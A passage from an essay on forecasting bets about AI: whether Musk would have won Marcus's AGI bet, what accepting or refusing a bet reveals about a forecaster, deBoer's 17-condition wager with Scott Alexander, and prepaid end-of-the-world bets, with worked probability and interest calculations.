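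In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a similar objection to placing AI and people on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman abilities in others. If they are right, more testing would give the judge a more detailed profile of strengths and weaknesses but wouldn't settle whether AI or people are smarter overall.

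A high benchmark score may also partly reflect practice. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's standard colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Musk could reply that people practise for exams too, and that Marcus's offer had no rule against it.

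### Had AGI already arrived?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) made the strongest public case that it does. The four researchers, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, started from a common definition of general intelligence as a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They argued that a machine shouldn't have to do everything, since no individual human can. They also argued that people infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining the brain, and that AI should be judged the same way.

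Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into levels. Adequate conversation belongs to the lowest level, olympiad medals and PhD-level problem-solving to an expert level, and revolutionary scientific discoveries to a superhuman level above that. They thought that current models had reached the expert level, and that general intelligence does not require the superhuman one. They also considered motor skills separate from intelligence, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. On their view, the physical half of Marcus's list would have been irrelevant.

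Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version in Marcus's newsletter. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that the essay changed the meaning of AGI. It says the term originally meant flexible and reliable ability in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on known tests don't establish. It cites medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions. This suggests that the models were exploiting patterns in the test.

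Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite two analyses from 2023 to show that AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs, but these cannot measure what models could do at the end of 2025. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, but forecasts of this kind are disputed.

The deeper disagreement is about whether performance is enough to show intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to a study in which language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but used different criteria. The models also answered confidently where people held back because the evidence was weak. On the philosophy site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argued more generally that a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right reply to every typed question, but nobody would call it intelligent. Another commenter,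 Daniel Story, thought the essay was inconsistent because it defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismissed tasks that need a body as human-centred bias.

Maudlin's objection matters less for a bet than it does in philosophy, because two people can agree to pay out based only on what a system does. A look-up table could then meet the terms. Reliability matters whether or not the bet also considers how the system works, because a model that invents a legal case has failed at the task.

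Even if Chen and colleagues were right about all of this, their argument would not have won Musk the bet, because they argued that AI had matched the general intelligence of individual humans, while Marcus had offered to bet on AI "superior to the smartest individual humans". A judge at the end of 2025 should have rejected the claim about every intellectual task outright, and should also have rejected the claim about desk work, given the evidence from METR. Only the claim about tests was open to serious dispute. Musk might have won if the tests had been mostly academic exams, particularly if expert scores had been enough, but he would probably have lost if the judge had required AI to beat the best humans or had given much weight to unfamiliar puzzles.

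## What does accepting, refusing or losing a bet show about a forecaster?

Musk's silence in April 2024 might seem to show that he had never believed his own forecast, since a judge would probably have ruled against him at the end of 2025. Alex Tabarrok made the best-known argument for that inference during the 2012 American presidential election, after Nate Silver offered a bet to a television presenter.

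### Silver's offer to Joe Scarborough

Joe Scarborough, host of MSNBC's *Morning Joe*, had written that anybody who thought the race was anything but a toss-up was an ideologue and a joke. On 1 November, five days before the vote, Silver challenged him to bet. Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would give the same if Mitt Romney won. Silver's model gave Obama a 79 percent chance at the time, according to The Dish (2012).

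Scarborough suggested that he and Silver both donate, whoever won, HuffPost (2012) reported that day. Silver raised the stake to $2,000. Scarborough later agreed to give $1,000 after a reader offered to match it, but as a donation rather than a bet.

Margaret Sullivan, the public editor of *The New York Times*, wrote in *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012) that the offer helped critics who wanted to portray Silver as a partisan trying to sway the election. She also thought it inappropriate for someone the public saw as a *Times* journalist. Silver told her that the offer was "half playful and half serious". Rieder (2012), in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, asked why backing a prediction with cash was any more partisan than making it.

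### Tabarrok's argument

Tabarrok replied to Sullivan on Marginal Revolution that a bet "costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter", so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Under Silver's offer, the money would go to charity either way, so neither man could profit. If Silver really gave Obama a 79 percent chance, his expected loss was 21 percent of $1,000, or $210. If he privately thought the race was a toss-up and was inflating Obama's chances, his expected loss was $500, and the extra $290 is what Tabarrok calls a tax on bullshit.

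The tax reveals what a forecaster believes only under certain conditions:

- The forecaster has a private estimate and knows how it differs from the public one.
- He expects to pay if he loses.
- The extra cost is large enough to affect his decision.
- His other reasons for accepting or refusing don't outweigh it.

Tabarrok mainly defended the claim about cost. In *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), he added that a tax also reduces the supply of whatever is taxed. People who expect a challenge will think more carefully and speak more precisely, which he thought was one reason prediction markets work well even with small stakes.

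Silver's offer was a poor test of Scarborough, though. If Scarborough sincerely thought the race was a toss-up, he had no financial reason to accept, because he would expect only to break even in an ordinary bet at equal stakes and to give away $500 in this one. If Silver had instead put up $2,000 against Scarborough's $1,000 and let the winner keep the money, Scarborough, at 50 percent, would have expected to gain $500, and Silver, at 79 percent, would have expected to gain $370. A refusal would then have revealed more about Scarborough's beliefs, since he would have been turning down a bet he expected to profit from.

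The two men may also have disagreed less than they thought. Sullivan and Rieder both pointed out that Silver was forecasting who would win the presidency, and that a candidate can be very likely to win even when the popular vote is close.

Obama won, and reports differ on whether there had been a bet. HuffPost wrote that Scarborough had lost one and that he mentioned a donation to Hurricane Sandy relief in Silver's name. University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle* reports that Scarborough refused the bet and Silver gave $1,000 to charity himself, which fits the reports from 1 November better. Scarborough still apologised to Silver in a column for "leaning in too hard", according to Salon (2012).

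### Drawing the side at random

Tabarrok thought Sullivan was worried that the bet gave Silver an interest in an Obama victory. As in the scheme with Silver's salary, he proposed choosing Silver's side at random and setting the stakes by the model's odds. If the model gave Obama a 79 percent chance, the person backing Obama would put up $79 and the person backing Romney $21.

The random draw removes the tax on insincere forecasts along with the partisanship. Suppose Silver published 79 percent but privately believed 50. At those stakes, backing Obama would cost him $29 on average and backing Romney would gain him $29. Before the draw he would expect to break even, as he would if he believed 79 percent, so he could agree just as readily. Tabarrok's proposal therefore answers Sullivan but undermines his own claim that willingness to bet signals belief, which holds only if a sceptic chooses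 the side.

### What the bet was worth to Musk

Suppose Musk sincerely gave his claim a 60 percent chance, which is a fair reading of "probably". At equal stakes of $1 million, the bet was worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 − 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $200,000 to him on average. If he privately gave the claim only 20 percent, he would have expected to lose $600,000 on average. For nearly anyone else, that $800,000 difference would be a very large penalty for overstating their confidence.

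Forbes (2024) estimated Musk's wealth at $195 billion, using stock prices from 8 March, a month before his interview. The estimate is rough; Bloomberg's figures for most of the richest people were different (Pringle, 2024). The median American household was worth $192,900 in 2022, according to Federal Reserve survey figures in Fortune (2023). The table shows what the same fractions of wealth would be for that household.

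| | Musk | Median household |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $195 billion | $192,900 |
| Stake in Marcus's offer | $1 million | $0.99 |
| Average gain if he believed 60 percent | $200,000 | $0.20 |
| Average loss if he believed 20 percent | $600,000 | $0.59 |
| Stake with Hankejh's offer | $10 million | $9.89 |

Musk held much of his wealth in company shares, which he couldn't spend directly. But even if only one percent of his wealth had been available, the $1 million stake would have been like $99 to the household. The money alone gave him little reason to accept the bet if he believed his forecast, or to refuse it if he didn't. His decision probably depended more on things like his reputation, his opinion of Marcus, or whether he noticed the offer.

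The stake mattered much more to Marcus than to Musk. In 2022, Marcus had described half a million dollars as real money to him and Wadhwa. But an offer at equal stakes would show only that he thought Musk's claim had less than a 50 percent chance of being right. He also had a newsletter about AI, and the offer could bring him readers even if Musk ignored it.

Risk aversion is a good reason for ordinary people to refuse a bet, but it hardly applies to Musk. Economists often assume that people value money by the logarithm of their wealth, so that a gain of one percent is worth about the same to someone rich as to someone poor. Imagine that the median household could stake $100,000, at equal stakes, on something it thought 60 percent likely. It would gain $20,000 on average, but its average change in log wealth would be

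0.6 × ln(292,900/192,900) + 0.4 × ln(92,900/192,900) ≈ −0.04

The household should refuse, because for them the bet is as bad as losing about $7,900 for certain. By the same formula, risk aversion would reduce the $200,000 value of Musk's bet by about $2.50.

A commentator can usually avoid this problem by betting less. One reader of Econlib (2016) argued that if you won't risk a tiny fraction of your wealth on a claim, you shouldn't use it to justify restricting other people's freedom. This seems fair for small bets, but small bets also cost an insincere person the least.

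### How much acceptance and refusal can show

Suppose 100 forecasters believe what they say in public and 100 do not. Someone offers each of them a bet, and 30 of the sincere forecasters and 10 of the insincere ones accept. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Tabarrok's argument that sincere people are more willing to bet.

Suppose 200 forecasters are offered a bet, and half of them are sincere. If 30 of the sincere forecasters and 10 of the others accept, an onlooker who was 50 percent confident that a forecaster was sincere should become 75 percent confident when he accepts. Of the 160 who refuse, 70 are sincere, so a refusal should lower the onlooker's confidence only to about 44 percent. A refusal shows less because most forecasters refuse whether or not they are sincere.

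Musk's silence probably showed even less than that. In the market run by Marcus's reader, the crowd gave him only a 7 percent chance of accepting. If he was still three times as likely to accept if sincere, his chance of accepting would be 10.5 percent if sincere and 3.5 percent if not. A refusal would then lower an onlooker's confidence in his sincerity from 50 percent to 48 percent.

Marcus also made offers in 2022 and 2026. With the original figures of 30 and 10 percent, three refusals would reduce the onlooker's belief to 32 percent if each were separate evidence. But a person who ignores Marcus will ignore him every time, so the later refusals add little.

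Bryan Caplan reads refusal much more harshly, arguing on Econlib (2021) that people who never bet are privately aware of their own ignorance. That inference would be reasonable if sincere people nearly always accepted. If 90 of the 100 sincere forecasters took the bet and the insincere ones behaved as before, a refusal would lower the onlooker's belief that the forecaster is sincere to 10 percent. Caplan wants a norm that would make acceptance this common, but the inference is much weaker while most sincere people still refuse.

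The economist Scott Sumner passed up a bet that looked profitable to him. Before the 2024 presidential election, he blogged that Donald Trump had a 75 percent chance of winning. He recalled that betting markets put the chance at 60 to 65 percent, and Trump did win. Sumner explained on Econlib that a small win wasn't worth the bother of opening an account, and he asked readers not to assume that "non-bettors are cowards, or phonies".

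### Cowen, Smith and Caplan on bets and beliefs

Accepting a bet can be misleading too. The economics blogger Noah Smith bet the economist Brad DeLong that inflation would exceed 5 percent by July 2015. DeLong agreed to buy Smith a pizza dinner and pay him 49 times its cost if core consumer prices rose more than 5 percent in 12 months without unemployment averaging below 6 percent (DeLong 2014, *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*). Smith was risking one dinner to win 50, so his break-even probability was 1/51, and an onlooker might conclude that he thought high inflation at least 2 percent likely.

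But Smith (2013), in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, disclosed that he had made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, another economist, at 25 to 1. If inflation passed 5 percent, Smith would win 50 dinners and owe 25. If it didn't, he would lose one and win one, so he couldn't lose overall, whatever he believed about inflation. He said he made the bets partly to publicise how low inflation was, partly for the pizza, and partly to write about them.

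Smith's more general point was that a bet is only one part of a person's finances. Someone with savings in cash becomes poorer when prices rise, so she might bet on high inflation as insurance while thinking it unlikely. Musk, as an owner of xAI and Tesla, already stood to become richer if superhuman AI arrived early, which is also when a bet on his own forecast would have paid. Dourado argues similarly in *Some points on betting* that people's careers already depend heavily on their own success, and that betting on their own beliefs makes them depend on it even more. By this logic, Musk should have bet against his own forecast as insurance. But a million dollars was too little to insure him, so his other holdings don't explain his silence any better than risk aversion does.

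Tabarrok agreed that Smith's two bets revealed nothing about his beliefs, but thought such cases were unusual because most personal bets are hard to cancel out with another bet. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no market sells a contract on that. Dourado also thought that refusing a bet carries some information, because the money a sincere person expects to win should often outweigh the added risk.

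Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, went further than Smith. In a tweet that Smith quoted, he wrote, "I say portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". He thinks people make small bets mostly out of pride, much as they support a sports team. He would look at whom someone married and how they spend their money and time to find out what they believe.

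Cowen also used Caplan's own theory of "rational irrationality" against him. The theory holds that people think more rationally when being wrong has worse consequences for them. If so, Cowen argued, it is strange to look for people's real beliefs in small bets. This is a strong objection to small bets, and $1 million is a small bet for someone as rich as Musk.

Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on Bet On It, that nobody can deduce a person's beliefs from their investments, because most people often change their minds but rarely change their portfolios. He thinks people keep different questions in separate mental compartments, so the best way to find out what someone believes about inflation is to press them to bet on it. He conceded that Smith's and Cowen's theory probably works tolerably well for sophisticated investors.

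Caplan has the better argument when the question is about a date, because a bet on 2025 would have paid off only if the forecast was right. Musk's stake in xAI suggests that he expected AI to be valuable, but the shares could pay off whether superhuman AI arrived in 2025 or 2035. They could also gain value if investors merely believed in the early date.

Cowen also worried that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", as quoted in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* Caplan answered that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down after constructive criticism. Dourado mostly sided with Tabarrok but shared some of Cowen's concern. If people learn that unusual claims attract challenges, they may repeat conventional views to avoid being challenged. Some of the unusual claims they withhold would have turned out to be true.

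### What losing a bet shows

Losing a bet is evidence against a forecast but doesn't refute it, since an event with a 60 percent chance fails to happen four times in ten. Suppose an onlooker thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 60 percent, as the forecaster claims, or 20 percent, as his critic claims. If the event doesn't happen, the onlooker should lower the probability that the forecaster was right from one in two to one in three, because that outcome had a 40 percent chance if the forecaster was right and an 80 percent chance if the critic was. If five separate 60 percent forecasts all failed, the evidence against the forecaster would be much stronger, since that would happen only about 1 percent of the time if his figures were right.

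Winning a bet shows just as little about a forecaster. Obama's victory had a 79 percent chance if Silver was right and a 50 percent chance if the race was a toss-up. Someone who had thought both views equally likely should have been only 61 percent confident in Silver's after Obama won. Silver also called all 50 states correctly, which was better evidence than the one result he had offered to bet on, though many of those states were never in doubt.

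If Musk had bet on his 2024 guess and lost, the loss alone would have counted only moderately against him as a forecaster. It would have counted more when combined with the dates he had already missed for self-driving cars.

Losing a bet is worse for a forecaster who offered long odds. Sam Harris, quoted in Mediaite's *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet, Describes Falling*, says the 1,000-to-1 terms of his Covid bet with Musk reflected Musk's near certainty that he was right. If Musk really put his chance of losing at one in a thousand, someone who put it at 50 percent gave the actual result about 500 times the probability Musk did. Caplan cautions on Econlib (2017) that losing at 1,000 to 1 might show only that the loser was foolish to offer those odds, not that he was wrong about the underlying issue. Musk seems to have been wrong about both the odds and the virus, since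 he had dismissed fears about it as a "dumb" panic, as Nolan reports.

The Covid bet supports Tabarrok's point about sincerity, because Musk probably believed what he was betting on. But a bet only taxes a forecaster who pays when he loses. When Sumner explained why he avoids bets with strangers, he suggested that Musk might be an exception because "he’s so famous he’d be pressured to pay up". A month later, Harris published his account of Musk not paying.

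Cowen lost a bet to Caplan on unemployment. According to a reader of Caplan's Econlib post about the bet, Cowen had given 10-to-1 odds that the American unemployment rate would not fall below 5 percent within 20 years. He needed to be about 91 percent sure for that to be a good bet. After losing, he complained that betting locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome and turns a discussion into a contest for status. He also argued that weak wages showed the labour market had not really returned to normal. Caplan replied that the loss didn't prove Cowen's theory wrong but was an "ironclad reason to reduce confidence" in it and in his judgement.

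Caplan treats a single bet as weak evidence about a forecaster. He compares it to a tennis match, which the weaker player can win by luck, and compares a long betting record to a tennis ranking. He had won 14 out of 14 bets by June 2017 and expected to reach 22 out of 22 in January 2021. If each of the first 14 had been a coin toss, his chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 16,384.

But counting wins ignores the odds, as one of his readers pointed out. Someone who makes 14 bets, each with a 90 percent chance of winning, will win them all about 23 percent of the time, and if the odds are fair he will make no money on average. A bettor who takes 20-to-1 odds on events with a 10 percent chance will lose about nine bets out of ten but gain an average of $1.10 for each dollar staked. Sumner admired Caplan's record but thought that many of his opponents had taken foolish positions. Total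 winnings relative to the amounts at risk would measure skill better than the number of wins.

Bettors can also improve their records by choosing easy bets while continuing to make wild claims they don't bet on. Caplan proposes that commentators promise to bet on any public statement or retract it. The rule would have to allow for probabilities, since someone who gives an event a 60 percent chance shouldn't have to accept a bet that breaks even only at 80 percent. Marcus's offer would meet that requirement if the stakes were equal, because anyone who thinks an event will "probably" happen gives it more than a 50 percent chance. But it lacked the written terms Musk would have needed to know what he was betting on or retracting.

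## Why do so few prominent forecasters accept bets on AI?

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy in the next three years. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped to write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Unlike Marcus's 2024 offer to Musk, which had almost no terms, deBoer's had 17 written conditions, but he and Alexander still didn't agree on a bet. Because vagueness wasn't the obstacle, the case is useful for judging the other reasons people give for refusing.

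### The terms of a "normal" economy

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer argued that people who make extraordinary claims carry the burden of proof, and he thought journalists had stopped asking for proof. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's reason for betting on economic statistics. They are "more-or-less objective", whereas nobody has a scientific definition of AGI, so people can keep changing what counts as AGI.

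Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market on the offer, lists what must be true on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win:

- Unemployment is at or below 18 percent, at least 68 percent of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force, and no occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lost half its jobs.
- Real GDP is between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its February 2026 level, and labour productivity has not grown by more than 8 percent in any year or 20 percent over the three years.
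- The S&P 500 share index is between 60 percent below and 225 percent above its February 2026 level, and inflation has averaged between −2 and 18 percent a year.
- The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2 and 35 percent, and the five largest companies make up no more than 65 percent of the S&P 500's value.
- Employment has not fallen by more than 35 percent in professional and business services, or by more than 45 percent among software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers combined. The median real wage in computing and mathematical jobs has not fallen by more than 60 percent, and graduates still earn at least 30 percent more than people who finished only high school.
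- The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, is below 0.60. The top 1 percent receive less than 35 percent of income, the top 0.1 percent own less than 30 percent of wealth, and median household income has not fallen by more than 40 percent relative to the mean.

### Why 17 safe conditions make a risky bet

DeBoer wins only if all 17 conditions hold. Each looks generous, since he could still win if share prices halved or unemployment reached 17 percent. But if each condition had a 97 percent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, his chance of winning would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60 percent. At 96 percent each, his chance would be about even.

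The conditions aren't independent, because one event could break several of them. A depression would raise unemployment and cut GDP and share prices. This helps deBoer, because he loses no more if a depression breaks two conditions than if it breaks one.

In *Will the US economy still be normal*, a companion market on Manifold, traders priced the conditions of deBoer's bet separately. They gave 86 percent to the GDP condition, 85 percent each to employment in the five professions and to the top 1 percent's income share, 78 percent to productivity, and 71 percent to the occupational categories. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 34 percent, and the other 12 conditions would lower it further. Yet on 23 February traders gave deBoer a 61 percent chance of winning the whole bet, fairly close to the maximum of 71 percent set by his least likely condition.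 Traders apparently expected the conditions to fail mostly together. The separate prices may also be too low, since correcting one ties up a trader's play money until 2029.

Kling also gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning, and noted that deBoer's chances are lower because he needs every condition to hold. An AI-run account on Manifold went through several of the conditions, called them "absurdly wide", and thought 85 to 90 percent was fairer.

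The condition about occupations is the weakest. The BLS publishes figures for broad groups and for hundreds of narrow occupations, and "occupational category" could mean either. Kling thought deBoer had been rash, because some small category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A commenter on Manifold suggested interpreters and translators as an example. On the forum LessWrong, *zeshen's Shortform* sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. If AI eliminated half of all translation jobs, that would be a real effect, but most people would still call the economy normal.

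DeBoer could also lose for reasons unrelated to AI. A commenter under Kling's post, evidently deBoer himself, wrote that he had struggled to find thresholds that a non-AI catastrophe wouldn't break. He noted that unemployment had recently reached 15 percent for "an entirely non-AI reason", the pandemic, which explains why he set the threshold as high as 18 percent.

One commenter on Manifold refused to bet on either side, complaining that the limits were too loose to mean anything. The economy could grow at an unprecedented rate, the commenter argued, and deBoer would still win. The GDP limit alone would allow growth of about 10.5 percent a year, or 35 percent over three years, but the productivity limit makes that very hard to reach. If output per hour rises by no more than 20 percent in that time, GDP can rise by 35 percent only if people also work at least 12.5 percent more hours.

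### Alexander's counter-offer

Alexander "balked and countered with a ten-year timeframe", according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which summarises an interview with deBoer and gives his side of the story. DeBoer called the reply a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He was also answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who by deBoer's account had said that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. DeBoer argued that nobody who believed this should find 18 percent unemployment extravagant.

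The argument works better against Amodei than against Alexander. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI, and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by adoption within three years is about 6 percent, and even then AI might not be doing half of the jobs until 2030, after deBoer's deadline. A rough interpolation of his figures gives about a one in five chance that it will be doing them by early 2036, when a ten-year bet would end.

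AI could break one of deBoer's conditions long before it did half of all knowledge work, so these figures don't settle what Alexander should have thought of the bet. They do show that his stated view was closer to ten years than to three. Kling similarly expected many or all of deBoer's benchmarks to be broken within six or eight years, though he thought deBoer would probably win a three-year bet.

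Manifold's price implied a 39 percent chance that Alexander would win the bet. At $5,000 a side, he would have lost $1,100 on average, which is a good enough reason to decline. DeBoer's complaint still has some force, because Alexander had put his name to a scenario with 2027 in its title, and he now says he mostly defers to its publisher's newer, longer timelines.

Instead of asking for more time, Alexander could have kept the 2029 deadline and asked for better odds. If he thought deBoer had a 61 percent chance, a fair bet would have been about $7,800 from deBoer against $5,000 from Alexander. TBPN Digest mentions no such proposal, and described the bet as unsettled on 18 February.

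### Terms, time and reputation

Someone challenged to a bet has good reason to distrust terms the challenger wrote. DeBoer's terms mostly worked against deBoer himself, but Alexander would have had to study 17 statistics to find that out. If the challenger is willing to negotiate, though, bad terms don't excuse refusing to bet, because the other person can strike out a clause or propose a new one.

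Negotiating a bet can take a lot of time. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, debated the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at length about how suddenly AI would advance. They struggled to find anything to bet on. One reader complained that Christiano couldn't get Yudkowsky to bet. Another replied that Yudkowsky had put a lot of time into it, and cared more about understanding where he and Christiano disagreed.

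Readers who wanted to bet against Alexander's June figures had similar trouble. One offered him 3 to 1 that employment in knowledge work wouldn't collapse by the end of 2027. That reader was treating Alexander's 25 percent chance of AGI as a 25 percent chance of mass unemployment, which Alexander had never claimed. Another wanted to settle what counted as knowledge work, whether to count jobs or types of job, and what it meant to replace a worker.

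This work pays poorly for a busy person. Someone who is 60 percent sure of winning $5,000 at equal stakes expects to gain $1,000, which is $50 an hour if the terms take 20 hours to write. But some bets need almost no drafting, such as those on a number the government publishes. In September 2025, Vasco Grilo, a donor to charities who often bets on AI, bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that American unemployment in 2027 would be below 8 percent. Manheim said he thought the terms were close to fair and that he had no large edge. Forecasters can therefore reasonably cite lack of time when a bet would require defining AGI with a stranger, but that excuse is weak for a bet on unemployment.

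Reputation can matter more than the stake. The same forecaster, who expects to gain $1,000, should refuse if losing would also do more than $2,500 of damage to his readership, client base or standing, and winning would bring him nothing extra. The challenger's reputation, by contrast, often stands to gain from the bet. DeBoer wrote in his subtitle that betting was the only way to get anybody to take scepticism seriously, and said he hoped to "get a little juice" from the offer, which could bring him attention even if Alexander refused.

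This explains many refusals, but it is a poor defence for someone who publishes dates.

A forecaster who is wrong in public ought to lose some standing even without a bet, and the bet mainly makes the mistake harder to forget. The fear of losing standing is more reasonable when onlookers would treat a lost bet as a disgrace even if the forecaster had claimed only a 60 percent chance of winning. Publishing that probability alongside the bet helps.

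Alexander's caution about deBoer's offer can't have come from a general dislike of betting. In June 2022 he bet that AI image generators would be able to handle complicated descriptions by June 2025. He claimed victory in September 2022, but was somewhat embarrassed when an independent evaluation found that the pictures weren't good enough. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reported that a later model had finally succeeded.

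### Waiting for the money, and doubting it will come

A long bet can be unattractive even to someone who expects to win. Suppose two people each put $5,000 into escrow that pays no interest, and either could have earned 5 percent a year after inflation elsewhere. With a probability p of winning, a bettor comes out ahead only if

2p > 1.05^T

where T is the number of years. For a three-year bet, p has to be above 58 percent. For a ten-year bet, it has to be above 81 percent. By this measure, Alexander's longer term would have made the bet much worse for both men, unless they kept the money invested.

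Investing the escrowed money in an index fund removes most of this cost. Bettors can also keep their own money until the end, but then each has to trust the other to pay. Harris's account of his Covid bet with Musk shows that even a rich counterparty may not pay. That risk is probably tolerable when the stakes are small and both people have reputations to protect. But if strangers are betting $10 million, it would be reasonable to insist on escrow, and unreasonable to refuse the bet without first asking for it.

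### Employers, inside knowledge and shares

An employer may object to a bet whatever its terms, as Sullivan did to Silver's offer. AI companies have a further reason to object because their staff can see test results for unreleased models. An employee who bets that AI will pass some test by December may already know that it has. If an outsider offers such bets to everyone at the company, the people who accept will tend to be those who know he is wrong. Executives can also influence the result by choosing when to release a model.

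This is a good reason for people at AI companies not to bet on their own products. It hardly applies to bets on national unemployment, which no lab can measure in advance, so it doesn't excuse an executive who predicts mass job losses from betting. It also doesn't apply to independent writers. Brundage had already left OpenAI when he made his bet with Marcus.

Dourado's point about risk gives people whose careers or shares depend on AI another reason to refuse a bet on rapid progress, though not a bet against it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the bettor Remmelt expects a crash by 2029 and treats the bet as a hedge. If the crash comes, he plans to spend his winnings on building a movement, because money for that might be useful then. Financial exposure to AI matters for large stakes, but an employee with $2 million in company shares can't seriously cite it as a reason to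 refuse a $5,000 bet.

### What is money worth after AGI?

Unlike a bet on metal prices, a bet that AGI will arrive may pay out when the winner has little use for the money. If AI kills everyone, the winner can't spend it, and if AI makes everyone rich, the winnings may hardly matter. If AGI doesn't arrive, the person who bet on it loses money that would still be useful.

Suppose each side stakes the same amount, and a dollar after AGI is worth only a fraction v of a dollar in an ordinary future. The believer gains on average only if pv > 1 − p, or

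p > 1 / (1 + v)

If v is 1, the break-even probability is the usual 50 percent. If v is one tenth, the believer needs to be more than 91 percent sure, so someone who sincerely thinks AGI is 90 percent likely should refuse. If v is zero, the believer needs to be certain.

This is the best of the excuses, but it applies only to bets on extinction or on an economy so productive that money stops mattering. At 19 percent unemployment, Alexander's side would win the bet and $5,000 would still be very useful. The excuse was also weak for Musk's guess about 2025, since AI could have become smarter than any one human months or years before it changed what money could buy.

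### Prepaid bets on the end of the world

In a prepaid bet, the person who doubts the catastrophe pays the pessimist up front. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end. Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in 2017. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) quotes its central term, which is that the world hasn't ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" on 1 January 2030.

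Caplan reports that for years nobody else tried to make the same bet with him, although Yudkowsky had many followers. Greg Colbourn accepted in 2026. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date.

Colbourn already had a larger bet of this kind with Grilo. In 2024 Colbourn thought that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo currently favours The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

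In all three bets, the optimist doubles his money in real terms if the world survives and the pessimist pays. A prepaid bet is then much like a loan. If r is the yearly real interest rate, (1 + r)^T = 2, so

r = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Bet | Years until repayment | Implied real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 12 to 13 | 5.5 to 5.9 percent |
| Caplan and Colbourn | under 4 | at least 18.9 percent |
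| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.67 | 20.8 percent |

Caplan counts the 2017 bet as lasting 12 years, though a bet made at the start of that year would have run for 13. His 2026 bet works out at about 21 percent if it runs for 3.7 years. Grilo measures his own bet from the start of June 2024 to the end of January 2028.

Caplan says the newer bet is a much better deal for him. He adds that people who fear AI should see his defeat as more foreseeable now than in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. But Colbourn still agreed to a far higher interest rate than Yudkowsky did.

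Grilo also worked out how sure he needed to be of getting paid. He could have earned about 5 percent a year in shares, which over 3.67 years would turn €1 into €1.20. The bet would turn €1 into €2, so it would beat shares if he received, on average, more than 60 percent of the €2 (1.20 / 2). He expected to receive 90 percent. Since he thought extinction almost impossible, nearly all of his risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

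Readers raised this risk in the comments. One argued that somebody who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to save for the repayment, or to care about a bad reputation afterwards. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that people who damage the commons for short-term gain caused the whole problem. Another reader was willing to bet up to $10,000, but only if Colbourn secured the bet against something like a building. Colbourn had heard, at second hand from a lawyer, that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

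A prepaid bet pays the pessimist up front because winnings would be worthless after the end of the world, but the optimist must then rely on the pessimist's honesty and solvency. Escrow doesn't solve this, because the pessimist is supposed to spend the money. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end of the world than if he had never bet. Two readers made this point, drawing on an argument by Yudkowsky.

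### Would an ordinary loan be cheaper?

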